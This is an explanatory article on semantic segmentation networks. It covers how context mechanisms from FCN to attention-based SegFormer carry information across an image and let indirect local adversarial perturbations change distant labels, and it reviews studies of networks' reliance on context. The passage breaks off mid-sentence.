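# How global context lets local attacks spread through semantic segmentation networks

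## What is semantic segmentation, and what is an indirect attack on it?

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of labeling every pixel of an image with a class from a fixed list, such as road, building, car or person. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues phrase the task as the question "to which class does each pixel belong?" The output is a label map the same size as the image. Neural networks now perform this task, usually for automated driving, robotics and video surveillance.

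Most of these networks label a pixel partly from context, which is information from outside the pixel's immediate surroundings. Context makes the labels more accurate, but it also makes indirect attacks possible, in which someone alters one area of an image to change the labels of another, unaltered area.

### From pixels to labels

An image of H × W pixels goes into the network, and for each pixel i the network returns N numbers, one per class. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*, write the labelling rule as a maximum over these numbers:

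$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_{j\in\{1,\dots,N\}} f_i^{\,j}(x)$$

The numbers are called logits, and the gap between the two highest is called the margin. A pixel with logits of 4.1 for car, 3.8 for bus and 0.5 for road gets the label car, with a margin of 0.3. Any change to the image that raises the bus logit by more than 0.3 relative to the car logit flips the label, however small it looks to a person.

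The network computes its logits through a series of layers, many of them convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights across its input. At each stop, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. A pooling layer also slides a window, but it outputs the largest or the average of the values under it. The stride is the distance from one stop to the next. With a stride of 2, a layer's output is half as wide and half as high as its input. The grid a layer produces is called a feature map, and in a real network each position holds a vector of many numbers.

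We can show what these layers do together with a row of eight pixels whose brightness values are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50.

- A convolution with weights (−1, 0, 1) and stride 1 gives 0, 40, 40, 0, 0, 0, which marks the edge between dark and bright.
- Pooling that keeps the larger value of each pair, with stride 2, gives 40, 40, 0.
- A second convolution, with weights (1, 1, 1), gives the single value 80.

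Now change the eighth pixel from 50 to 90. The first layer's output ends in 40 instead of 0, the pooled row becomes 40, 40, 40, and the final value rises to 120. All eight pixels can influence that value, so all eight belong to its receptive field, although no window was wider than three. Without the pooling layer the two convolutions would reach only five pixels. In general, a layer l with window width $k_l$ enlarges the receptive field r according to the strides s of the layers before it:

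$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) explains such calculations for convolution and pooling layers, and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) provides derivations and an open-source library. The formula gives the outer limit of the receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) finds that influence inside the field follows a Gaussian curve, and that the area where it is large enough to matter, called the effective receptive field, fills only a fraction of the full field.

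A small effective field can cause errors because local appearance often fits more than one class. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a boat beside a boathouse. A fully convolutional network (FCN), an early and widely used design for segmentation, labelled the boat "car", a reasonable guess from its shape alone. The river around it indicates that it is a boat, since cars are seldom on rivers. Another example is a pillow with nearly the same colour and texture as the sheet beneath it. Such errors led designers to add context modules, parts of a network that bring distant information to each position.

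### The attacker's problem

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker computes in order to make the network err. Nakka and Salzmann, in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, describe an attack on segmentation with two masks, grids of zeros and ones the size of the image. The perturbation mask M is 1 at the pixels that the attacker may change. The fooling mask F is 1 at the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

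$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(y^{t}_j,\,f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)\;+\sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y^{pred}_j,\,f(X+M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

Here X is the clean image and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, so M removes any change outside the permitted area. J is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives the stated label a high probability. The first sum pushes the predictions for pixels in F towards the attacker's labels $y^{t}$. The second keeps every other pixel at $y^{pred}$, its label before the attack, so that the whole map still looks plausible. The attacker doesn't need the correct labels, only the network's own output.

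Improving one sum tends to worsen the other. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, tried to hide all pedestrians in street scenes with noise over the whole image. With both sums weighted equally, the noise hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background, because background pixels far outnumber pedestrian ones. A weight of 0.9999 on the pedestrian sum raised the first figure to 92% and lowered the second to 86%. They also dropped a pixel from the loss once the network gave it the desired label with a confidence above 0.75, so that the remaining pixels would determine further changes to the noise.

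A norm budget ε limits the size of the change by requiring $\|M\odot\delta\|_p < \varepsilon$. With p = ∞, the budget caps the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. For example, shifting 100 pixel values by 0.01 each gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 and an l2 norm of 0.1. Shifting one value by 0.1 gives the same l2 norm but ten times the l-infinity norm, so an l2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places.

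The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent:

1. Start with δ = 0, the clean image.
2. Run the network on X + M⊙δ, compute the loss, and work backwards through the layers to find how the loss responds to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel in M by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss. Under an l-infinity budget only the sign of the gradient counts, so all pixels move by the same amount.
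4. Project the result back into the budget, by clipping each value to the range from −ε to ε or by shortening δ to the permitted length. Return to step 2.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr, in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the l-infinity version with limits from 0.25 to 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and chose 32 as the maximum because noise at that level is conspicuous. Nakka and Salzmann use a scale of 0 to 1, take at most 100 steps, and stop early once the attack has succeeded on 90% of the targeted pixels. Their l-infinity limit is 100 times the step size, which 100 sign steps can only just reach, so in practice the step size and the early stop determine how strong the noise gets. When they let the attack use all the static parts of a street scene, the largest change was between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the network, or roughly 5 to 18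 levels out of 255.

### Kinds of attack

In an indirect attack, the two masks share no pixels (M⊙F = 0). For example, the attacker might alter only the road in order to change the labels of the cars. Every pixel in F keeps its original values, so a label there can change only through information that the network carries over from M. Indirect attacks are therefore a way to measure the network's use of context as well as a threat. Where M borders F, even a modest receptive field covers pixels from both, so an attack is more informative when many untouched pixels separate the two masks.

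A direct attack alters the same pixels whose labels it aims to change. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed noise for whole street scenes and then kept only the part that lay on people. In their example, this noise still hid most of the person pixels, but over the whole dataset it worked less well when the noise was tightly limited. They concluded that the noise on people was especially important. Their network was an FCN, so the finding may not hold for networks that make more use of context.

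The objective above describes a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the new labels. An untargeted attack replaces the first sum with $-J(y^{pred}_j,\cdot)$ and allows any label other than the original. Untargeted attacks are easier, but they tend to produce an unnatural label map that a defence can detect. Researchers who study driving therefore often choose the nearest background class as the target, so that the network labels a car as part of the road or wall beside it.

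An image-specific perturbation is made for one image, while a universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Metzen and colleagues obtained a universal perturbation by averaging the gradient over a set of training images at every step. Nakka and Salzmann also train one, confined to a small rectangle in the centre of the image, and set F to the entire image. Because M and F then overlap, the attack is not strictly indirect, and a success rate over the whole image combines results for labels inside the rectangle with results for labels far from it. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues avoid this by measuring accuracy separately inside and outside the altered area.

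Perturbations also differ in how visible they are. Small-norm noise is almost invisible, but the attacker must control the digital image to add it. An adversarial patch is a visible, optimised pattern that replaces a small area of the image or is printed and placed in the scene. The universal rectangle lies between the two. Its budget of 0.3 equals about 77 brightness levels, more than twice the value that Arnab and colleagues call conspicuous.

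Computing the gradient in step 2 requires the network's weights. An attack with full access to them is called a white-box attack, and most work on local attacks assumes this access. Nakka and Salzmann justify the assumption by arguing that a defence must withstand the strongest attack available, and that an attacker can often reconstruct a close copy of a deployed model. They also note that attacks made without access transfer poorly between segmentation architectures, especially when targeted. White-box results are best read as an estimate of what a well-informed attacker could do, and they likely overstate what an attacker without that knowledge could do.

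### Datasets and measures

Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, a set of street scenes taken from behind a car's windscreen in 50 cities, most of them German. It has 5,000 finely labelled images (2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing), and its evaluation uses 19 classes. Annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image. The images are 2048 × 1024 pixels, but attack studies usually halve both dimensions to save memory. Pascal VOC is more varied. It consists of photographs from Flickr, with labels for 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to sheep, and everything else labelled as background.

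The standard measure of accuracy is intersection over union. For one class it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that rightly carry the label, FP those that carry it wrongly, and FN those that should carry it and do not. A network that finds 80 of 100 car pixels and wrongly adds 20 others scores 80/120, or 0.67. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. In attack studies the term has a second use: Nakka and Salzmann compare the labels after the attack with the network's own labels before it, inside F only. A value near 1 then means that the attack achieved nothing, and a value near 0 that it replaced almost every label.

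The attack success rate is the share of pixels in F that take the attacker's label or, in an untargeted attack, any new label. Nakka and Salzmann's targeted attacks stopped early once they had changed enough pixels, so a reported rate of 90% might have risen with more steps. In most of their experiments, more than 98% of the pixels outside F kept their labels, so the second sum in the objective worked as intended.

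### From whole-image noise to local attacks

The first attacks on segmentation networks changed the entire image. In March 2017, Fischer and colleagues hid over 85% of the person pixels in Cityscapes scenes by changing pixel values by at most about 10 brightness levels, while preserving over 97% of the background labels. In the same month, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) treated every pixel as a separate target and assigned each a wrong class. This lowered the mIoU of an FCN on Pascal VOC from 65.49% to 4.09%. When the same noise was shuffled at random, the mIoU was 65.47%, so the damage came almost entirely from the arrangement of the noise rather than its amount.

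Metzen and colleagues followed in April with their universal noise. One version made an FCN return nearly the same street scene for any input, and on unseen images 91% of pixels matched the attacker's map. They also tested this noise on a different network, Zhao and colleagues' PSPNet, where it disrupted the labels but could not control them. PSPNet's IoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, and its output overlapped with the attacker's map by only 9.5%.

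Arnab and colleagues made the first broad comparison of robustness in 2018, with eight architectures. An attack with a budget of 0.25, which usually leaves the rounded pixel values unchanged, still reduced every network's IoU by at least 9%. PSPNet was the most accurate on clean images but not the most robust. In another network, adding a context module raised accuracy and slightly lowered robustness on Cityscapes at every budget. This hints that using context makes networks less robust, but an attack on the whole image cannot establish that, because it alters each misclassified pixel as well as its neighbours.

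Local attacks began in image classification, with a universal patch in 2017 and stickers on traffic signs in 2018. By 2019 researchers had extended patches to object detectors and to networks that estimate motion between video frames. Many of these patches covered the object they were meant to disguise. In 2020 Nakka and Salzmann applied local attacks to segmentation, altering a region away from the objects whose labels they wanted to change. These indirect attacks affected networks with context modules far more than a plain FCN.

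## How do segmentation networks bring distant information to each pixel?

Segmentation networks differ in how many layers a signal needs to cross the image. In a plain FCN, the signal spreads a little further with each layer and may never reach the other side. In a network with global pooling or attention, a single layer connects every position on the feature map with every other.

In a street scene of 1024 × 512 pixels, a wall might stand near the left edge with a car 600 pixels to its right. Whether a change to the wall can affect the car's logits, and by which route, depends on the network's architecture. The designs below are ordered roughly from the least direct connection to the most direct. Researchers usually measure what a component adds to accuracy by ablation, training the same network with and without it and comparing the mIoU on clean images.

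### Stacked windows: FCN and U-Net

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, built the FCN from existing image classifiers such as VGG-16. A classifier ends in fully connected layers, which discard all positions and return one set of scores for the whole image. Long and colleagues treated these layers as convolutions with very large windows, so that the network could slide over an image of any size and return a grid of scores. Every layer then has the form

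$$y_{ij} = f_{ks}\big(\{x_{si+\delta i,\;sj+\delta j}\}_{0\le \delta i,\,\delta j<k}\big)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the vector at position (i, j), k is the width of the window, s is the stride, and f is the operation, for example a weighted sum or a maximum. Each output depends on k × k neighbouring inputs and on nothing else. The final grid is 32 times coarser than the image in each direction. Bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest grid values, brings the scores back to full size.

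The receptive field of the VGG version is 404 pixels wide. By the formula in the previous section, the layers up to the fifth pooling account for 212 of these pixels. The first converted layer, with a 7 × 7 window at stride 32, adds the other 6 × 32 = 192. Altering the wall can therefore affect predictions about 200 pixels to the side, plus up to 32 more through the interpolation. The car is farther away than that, so no alteration to the wall can change the car's predicted label.

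To recover fine detail, the FCN also has skip connections, which pass a feature map from an early layer directly to a late one. In the journal version of the paper, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) report an mIoU of 63.6% on Pascal VOC without skips, 65.0% with one from the fourth pooling layer, and 65.5% with another from the third. They also trained shortened networks that predict the labels directly from one of the pooling layers. Combined with the receptive fields, which follow from the formula, those results give a rough idea of what a wider view is worth:

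| Layer that supplies the prediction | Receptive field (pixels) | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Third pooling layer | 44 | 9.2 |
| Fourth pooling layer | 100 | 22.4 |
| Fifth pooling layer | 212 | 50.0 |
| Full network, no skips | 404 | 63.6 |

The shortened networks also have fewer layers, so part of the difference is due to depth. A wide receptive field doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An FCN built from another classifier, GoogLeNet, has a 907-pixel receptive field but scored 42.5% in a comparison where the VGG version scored 56.0%.

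Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) gave skip connections a larger role in *U-Net*, a network for microscope images. U-Net is an encoder-decoder, which first shrinks the feature map and then enlarges it. Each stage of the encoder, or contracting path, applies two 3 × 3 convolutions and a 2 × 2 max pooling with stride 2. After four such stages and two more convolutions, the decoder, or expanding path, begins. Each of its stages doubles the width and height of the map, appends the contracting path's map from the same level, and applies two 3 × 3 convolutions to the result.

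Context comes mostly from the bottom of the U, whose map is enlarged and passed upward. The skip connections mainly supply detail. The topmost one copies a map with a receptive field of only 5 pixels, and the next three copy maps with receptive fields of 14, 32 and 68 pixels, compared with 140 for the lowest map. Ronneberger and colleagues gave the expanding path many channels (the numbers in the vector at each position) so that context could propagate to the finer levels. The convolutions on the way up widen the receptive field to about 200 pixels, half that of the FCN. In the street scene, a signal from the wall would reach about 100 pixels to the side, and a deeper encoder would carry it further.

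U-Net reached an IoU of 92% and 77.5% on two cell-tracking datasets where the runners-up had 83% and 46%. Ronneberger and colleagues also trained it on artificially deformed images and published no ablation, so we can't tell from this lead how much the network gained from context.

### Windows with gaps: dilated convolutions and DeepLab

A dilated convolution, also called an atrous convolution, leaves gaps between the inputs under its window. In one dimension it computes

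$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r\cdot k]\,w[k]$$

where w holds the weights and the rate r is the distance between neighbouring inputs. A rate of 1 gives an ordinary convolution. For example, take the row of eight pixels from the previous section (10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50) and the weights (−1, 0, 1). At rate 2, the convolution compares pixels that are four apart instead of two, and returns 40, 40, 40, 0. The window spans five pixels but still has only three weights.

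In the FCN, pooling widens the receptive field but makes the feature map coarser. Dilation eases this trade-off. Removing a pooling layer with stride 2 and doubling the dilation rate of every later convolution doubles the map's resolution in each direction and keeps the receptive field nearly as wide.

*Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions* (Yu and Koltun, 2015) builds a context module entirely out of such layers. It has seven 3 × 3 convolutions with rates of 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 1. The receptive field grows from 3 positions to 5, 9, 17, 33, 65 and 67, and raising a layer's rate adds no weights. The module works on a 64 × 64 map in which neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart in the image. A signal can cross 33 positions, or 264 pixels, within the module, and the layers before it add almost 200 pixels more. That links most pairs of pixels in an image of about 500 ×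 500 pixels, but in the street scene the wall is still too far from the car.

Yu and Koltun first tried training the module from random weights, which brought no improvement. They succeeded when they chose initial weights that made each layer pass its input on unchanged, so the module began by adding no context and learned to add it during training. On the Pascal VOC validation images, the basic module raised the mIoU from 69.8% to 71.3%, and a version with more channels reached 72.1%.

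*DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016) introduced atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), a module that applies several dilated convolutions to the same feature map side by side, at different rates, instead of in sequence. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) presented a revised version, DeepLabv3. Its ASPP has one 1 × 1 convolution and three 3 × 3 convolutions with rates of 6, 12 and 18, on a map 16 times coarser than the image. At rate 18, one layer links positions 288 image pixels apart, but each output draws on only nine positions, so earlier layers must supply the information from between them.

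DeepLabv3 gets its feature map from a ResNet, a much deeper classifier than VGG-16. According to Zhao and colleagues, the receptive field of a ResNet is larger than the input image, though its effective receptive field is much smaller. So a signal from the wall can in principle reach the car through DeepLabv3's ordinary layers, but it is probably weak when it arrives.

Higher rates soon stop helping. On a 65 × 65 map, the middle position has 32 positions on each side. At rate 36, the outer weights of a window centred there fall beyond the edge, on zeros, and only the central weight is applied to real data. The 3 × 3 convolution then acts as a 1 × 1 convolution and collects no context. Chen and colleagues observed this effect and added a global average to the module to compensate.

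One of their ablations isolates the effect of reach. They changed only the dilation rates of the three convolutions in the last block of a ResNet-101, from 2, 2 and 2 to 2, 4 and 8. This raised the mIoU on Pascal VOC from 68.39% to 73.45% without adding any weights. In a network with three further blocks, where the new rates applied to the added blocks too, the gain was only 0.26 points (from 75.76% to 76.02%), presumably because the extra blocks already provided most of the useful reach.

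### Averages over the whole image: ParseNet, DeepLabv3 and PSPNet

With global average pooling, distance no longer matters. It reduces a feature map with N positions to one vector:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j$$

Liu, Rabinovich and Berg (2015), in *ParseNet*, append this vector to the features at every position of an FCN. They had slid a patch of noise across an image to measure the effective receptive field, and found that it covered barely a quarter of the image. In ParseNet, a signal from the wall still passes through the ordinary layers to the nearest positions on the map, but it then enters the average and reaches the car one step later. If the map is 8 times coarser than the street scene, it has 128 × 64 = 8,192 positions, and each contributes 1/8,192 of the average.

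What the average does to the logits is simple to derive. ParseNet's last layer is linear, so apart from a rescaling of the vectors, the logits at position i are

$$f_i = A\,x_i + B\,g + b$$

where A, B and b are learned. The term Bg is the same at every position. In effect, the global context adds one number per class to the logits of the entire image, for instance raising "boat" and lowering "car" everywhere. A small shift of this kind flips only labels with a narrow margin, like that of the car pixel in the previous section. Liu and colleagues show that the shift can also cause errors. In one of their images, global context biases the network towards labelling a spotted horse as a dog.

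On Pascal VOC, adding the global vector raised the mIoU from 65.82% to 69.43%. This required rescaling the local and global vectors to comparable lengths before joining them. Without rescaling, the mIoU fell to 65.30%. On PASCAL-Context, which labels the whole scene in VOC photographs, the gain was smaller, from 36.6% to 38.2%. On SIFT Flow it was only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an FCN's effective receptive field already covers most of a SIFT Flow image, which measures only 256 × 256 pixels.

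DeepLabv3's image-level branch works similarly. It averages the last feature map, applies a 1 × 1 convolution with 256 filters, and copies the result to every position. The network then joins this result to the ASPP output and applies another convolution before computing the logits. Because that convolution can combine global and local features, the average's influence may differ from pixel to pixel, which is not possible in ParseNet.

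Zhao and colleagues argued that one vector is too little for a complex scene because it loses the spatial relations between things. Their PSPNet therefore averages over four grids, with 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 cells. For a cell that covers the set of positions $R_b$, the average is

$$g_b = \frac{1}{|R_b|}\sum_{j\in R_b} x_j$$

1. The pyramid pooling module computes one such vector for every cell of every grid.
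2. A 1 × 1 convolution reduces each grid to a quarter of the original number of channels.
3. Bilinear interpolation stretches each grid to the size of the feature map.
4. The network joins the four results to the original map and computes the labels from the combination.

On the 128 × 64 map of the street scene, each position has a weight of 1/8,192 in the 1 × 1 grid but about 1/228 in its cell of the 6 × 6 grid. The module therefore transmits signals from the same part of the image much more strongly than signals from far away. Signals from the wall reach the car through the 1 × 1 grid and, because interpolation blends neighbouring cells, to some extent through the 2 × 2 grid.

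Zhao and colleagues tested the module on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. Without it, the network had an mIoU of 37.23%. Adding a single average over the whole image raised this to 40.07%. Adding the three finer grids brought it to 41.07%, and reducing the channels brought it to 41.68%. The single average, the module's simplest part, accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain. It also helped more than replacing the 50-layer ResNet with a 269-layer one, which added another 2.13 points. With all four grids and no channel reduction, max pooling scored 40.18%, compared with 41.07% for average pooling.

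Liu and colleagues had also tried finer grids on Pascal VOC and saw no improvement. The two findings are compatible because VOC photographs mostly show one or two objects, so knowing which part of the image a feature comes from helps less.

### Weights computed from the image: PSANet, DANet and SegFormer

An average gives every position the same weight in every image. Attention instead computes the weights from the features, so two positions can be strongly connected in one image and barely connected in another.

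In PSANet, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *PSANet*, presented two years after PSPNet, a learned mask connects each position to all the others. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, writes the general operation as

$$z_i = \sum_{j} F(x_i, x_j, \Delta_{ij})\,x_j$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the position of j relative to i. PSANet replaces F with two simpler functions:

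$$z_i = \sum_j F_{\Delta_{ij}}(x_i)\,x_j + \sum_j F_{\Delta_{ij}}(x_j)\,x_j$$

The first sum collects information. If i is the car and j is the wall, the car's features determine the weight given to whatever lies 600 pixels to the left. In the second sum, which distributes information, the wall's features determine how much weight the wall has for a position 600 pixels to the right. Changing the wall can therefore alter both this weight and the information passed to the car.

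DANet, from *Dual Attention Network for Scene Segmentation* (2018), derives its weights from the similarity of features. Learned 1 × 1 convolutions turn each $x_i$ into three vectors, called the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. The new feature is a weighted sum of all values:

$$z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

The second expression is a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Suppose a map has three positions whose keys have similarities of 2, 0 and 0 to the car's query. The first position gets a weight of 0.79 and the others get about 0.11 each. If all three similarities were 0, each position would get a weight of one third, and attention would just take an average.

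DANet's formula does not include distance, so two positions with matching features are equally well connected whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the street. This takes a lot of memory and computation, because the weights form a table with N rows and N columns, where N is the number of positions. For the 128 × 64 map, the table has 67 million entries.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report top results for PSANet on ADE20K, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. Such rankings also depend on the underlying classifier and the training procedure, so they are weaker evidence for the value of context than PSPNet's ablation.

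The designs so far add attention near the end of a convolutional network. *SegFormer* (2021) instead uses attention throughout its encoder. The encoder is a transformer, a network that alternates attention layers with small networks that process each position separately. It starts from overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and produces progressively coarser maps over several stages. A light decoder then combines the stages' outputs into a label map.

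Full attention on the fine maps of the early stages would be too expensive, so SegFormer reduces the number of keys and values. If z is the list of all N feature vectors, then in the notation of *StaticSegFormer* (2026), slightly simplified, one attention head computes

$$H(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{zW^{Q}\,\big(R(z)W^{K}\big)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) R(z)\,W^{V}$$

where the W are learned matrices, d is the length of a query, and R(z) is a shortened version of z. *Segformer++* (2024) describes the shortening as a convolution with stride R, which leaves N/R² keys and values. (*SegFormer* itself uses the letter R for the reduction in the length of the list, and therefore gives the cost as N²/R.)

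For instance, a map of 256 × 128 positions has 32,768 queries. A stride of 8 reduces the number of keys to 512 and the number of weights from about 1.07 billion to 16.8 million. Each query still covers the whole image, but in blocks, so a query on the car can assign a high weight to the block that contains the wall, but not to a single position within it.

A signal from the wall can thus reach the car in the first attention layer and again in every later one, and the layers in between process the mixture further. In PSPNet, the pooling module makes that connection once, after the convolutional layers have finished. It is also harder to tell how much SegFormer gains from context, because attention is part of its encoder and a designer can't simply leave it out, as they could a pooling module.

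### Fast networks with several branches

A vehicle's segmentation network has to process images as fast as the camera supplies them, and many fast designs divide the work between branches. A shallow branch preserves detail, while a deeper one shrinks the image quickly and gathers context. A global average suits the deeper branch because it covers the whole image with almost no extra computation.

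*BiSeNet* (2018), an early example, has a spatial path and a context path. The spatial path has only three convolutions, each with stride 2, which yield a map 8 times coarser than the image. The context path uses a lightweight classifier and ends in global average pooling. On Cityscapes, this pooling step raised the mIoU from 67.42% to 68.42%, a smaller gain than ParseNet's on Pascal VOC or PSPNet's on ADE20K. *BiSeNet V2* (2020) keeps global average pooling in its context embedding block, which adds the average back to the features at each position. *Fast and Accurate Scene Parsing via Bi-direction Alignment Networks* (2021) keeps BiSeNet's two paths but adds PSPNet's pyramid pooling.

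The answer is less clear for other fast networks. ICNet, introduced in *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2017), processes the image at several resolutions in parallel and merges the results step by step. A comparison in *BiSeNet* lists PSPNet50 as ICNet's base model, so ICNet probably inherits PSPNet's pyramid pooling, including its global average. *Deep Dual-resolution Networks for Real-time and Accurate Semantic Segmentation of Road Scenes* (Hong, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DDRNet, whose two deep branches exchange information repeatedly. DDRNet has its own pyramid pooling module, intended to enlarge the effective receptive field. Such a module links all positions only if its coarsest level covers the entire feature map.

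*PIDNet* (2022) has three branches. Its small version reached 78.6% mIoU on the Cityscapes test set at 93.2 frames per second, and its large version reached 80.6%. One can't tell from these figures whether a global average contributes to the result. Anyone comparing the robustness of DDRNet and PIDNet should check the pooling layers in their public code before treating either network as local or global.

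### The designs compared

The last column of the table describes only the context mechanism. A fixed weight stays the same for every image after training. Even with fixed weights, the effect of a signal can vary, because max pooling and the activation functions between layers pass on some signals and block others, depending on the image.

| Architecture | Context mechanism | Can one layer link any two positions? | Weight of the link |
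|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Stacked convolutions and pooling | No | Fixed |
| U-Net | Contracting path, with the result carried up the expanding path | No | Fixed |
| Yu and Koltun's module | Dilated convolutions in sequence | No | Fixed |
| DeepLabv3, ASPP only | Dilated convolutions in parallel | No | Fixed |
| DeepLabv3, image-level branch | Global average | Yes | Fixed |
| ParseNet | Global average | Yes | Fixed |
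| PSPNet | Averages over four grids | Yes, through the 1 × 1 grid | Fixed |
| BiSeNet V1 and V2 | Global average in the deeper branch | Yes | Fixed |
| ICNet | Several resolutions, probably with PSPNet's pooling | Probably | Fixed |
| DDRNet | Pyramid pooling on a coarse map | Only if the coarsest level covers the whole map | Fixed |
| PSANet | Attention in two directions | Yes | Depends on the features and the relative position |
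| DANet | Attention by similarity | Yes | Depends on the features |
| SegFormer | Attention with reduced keys and values, throughout the encoder | Yes, but in blocks | Depends on the features |

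## How much do trained networks rely on context in ordinary images?

A network may connect two distant positions but make little use of the connection. The ablations in the previous section show that context modules raise accuracy on average, but not which parts of an image affect the label of a particular object. To find that out, researchers have erased objects from photographs, hidden everything around an object, and retrained networks without their context modules.

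Much of the observed reliance on context comes from co-occurrence, the tendency of certain classes to appear together in the training images. For example, cars tend to appear on roads, and keyboards in front of monitors. A network that has learned this can use an easy class to recognise a harder one, but it may fail when either appears without the other.

### Erasing objects from the image

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from ADE20K images and observed how the remaining labels changed. They tested UperNet, a segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 encoder.

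1. They took the outline of an object from the dataset's own labels and widened it slightly.
2. They deleted the pixels inside the outline, and a second network filled the hole with plausible background. This is called inpainting.
3. They ran UperNet on the original and the edited image and compared the IoU of each remaining class.

Inpainting fails on very large holes, so they erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the image and left background classes such as sky and road in place. For an erased class b and a remaining class a, they then computed

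$$AR(a,b)=\frac{\text{number of images in which erasing } b \text{ changes the IoU of } a \text{ by at least } \alpha}{\text{number of images that contain both } a \text{ and } b}$$

where α is a fixed threshold. Erasing cars affected the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, UperNet labelled part of a road as sidewalk once the car was gone. Erasing plants affected pots in 50% of cases, which is easier to excuse, since an empty pot looks much like a trash can. Most pairs of classes showed little or no effect. The measure also counts improvements, so 21% is not an error rate. For instance, UperNet labelled chairs and sofas better after an armchair had disappeared.

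The editing itself might have confused the network. To check this, Shetty and colleagues flipped the object's outline horizontally and inpainted that area instead, leaving the object in place. The labels stayed almost the same, though the paper shows this only for individual images. The small number of affected pairs also suggests that the editing wasn't the cause, because editing traces would probably have disturbed all classes.

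The original and edited images differ only where the object was, so the experiment shows that the car's pixels affect the road's labels. Cars usually touch the road, though, so it doesn't show how far the effect travels. In some published examples, erasing a small object changes labels far away, but AR does not take distance into account.

A network can be accurate and still rely on context in this way. In a parallel test on image classifiers, the classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88, but in more than 90% of the test images with a mouse, erasing some other object lowered the "mouse" score more than erasing the mouse did.

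As a remedy, Shetty and colleagues added images with erased objects to the training set and trained UperNet to give the remaining pixels the same labels with and without the object. In the best version, they mostly erased classes that the network already labelled well, and penalised it for still predicting the erased class inside the hole. Erasing cars then affected the road in only 9% of cases and the sidewalk in 14%. The mIoU on ordinary images rose slightly, from 0.377 to 0.385. Choosing the objects at random lowered the mIoU to 0.320, probably because this often removed beds, sofas and other large objects that are hard to inpaint.

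They also compared the two networks on 407 unedited photographs, 149 of them without cars:

| IoU | Road, with cars | Road, without cars | Sidewalk, with cars | Sidewalk, without cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UperNet | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| UperNet trained with edited images | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Photographs without cars probably also differ from the rest in other ways, so the missing cars may explain only part of the drop from 0.86 to 0.68. The difference between the two rows is better evidence, because both networks labelled the same photographs. It suggests that reliance on cars accounts for at least 0.04 of the drop for roads.

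In a smaller experiment with three classes (car, road and sidewalk), training with edited images lowered the overall mIoU from 0.774 to 0.742 when the training set was complete. It helped most when every training image contained at least two of the classes. In that case, the ordinary network scored 0.52 on test images with a single class, and the network trained with edited images scored 0.646.

### Finding the smallest context a label needs

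Erasing tests one suspected object at a time. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) instead hide everything outside a chosen object and then search for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's confidence.

Let R be a mask of the object and $x_R$ the image with everything outside R painted in one plain colour. A second mask S, with values between 0 and 1, determines how much of the original image x comes back at each place:

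$$x_S = S\odot x + (1-S)\odot x_R$$

The method then looks for

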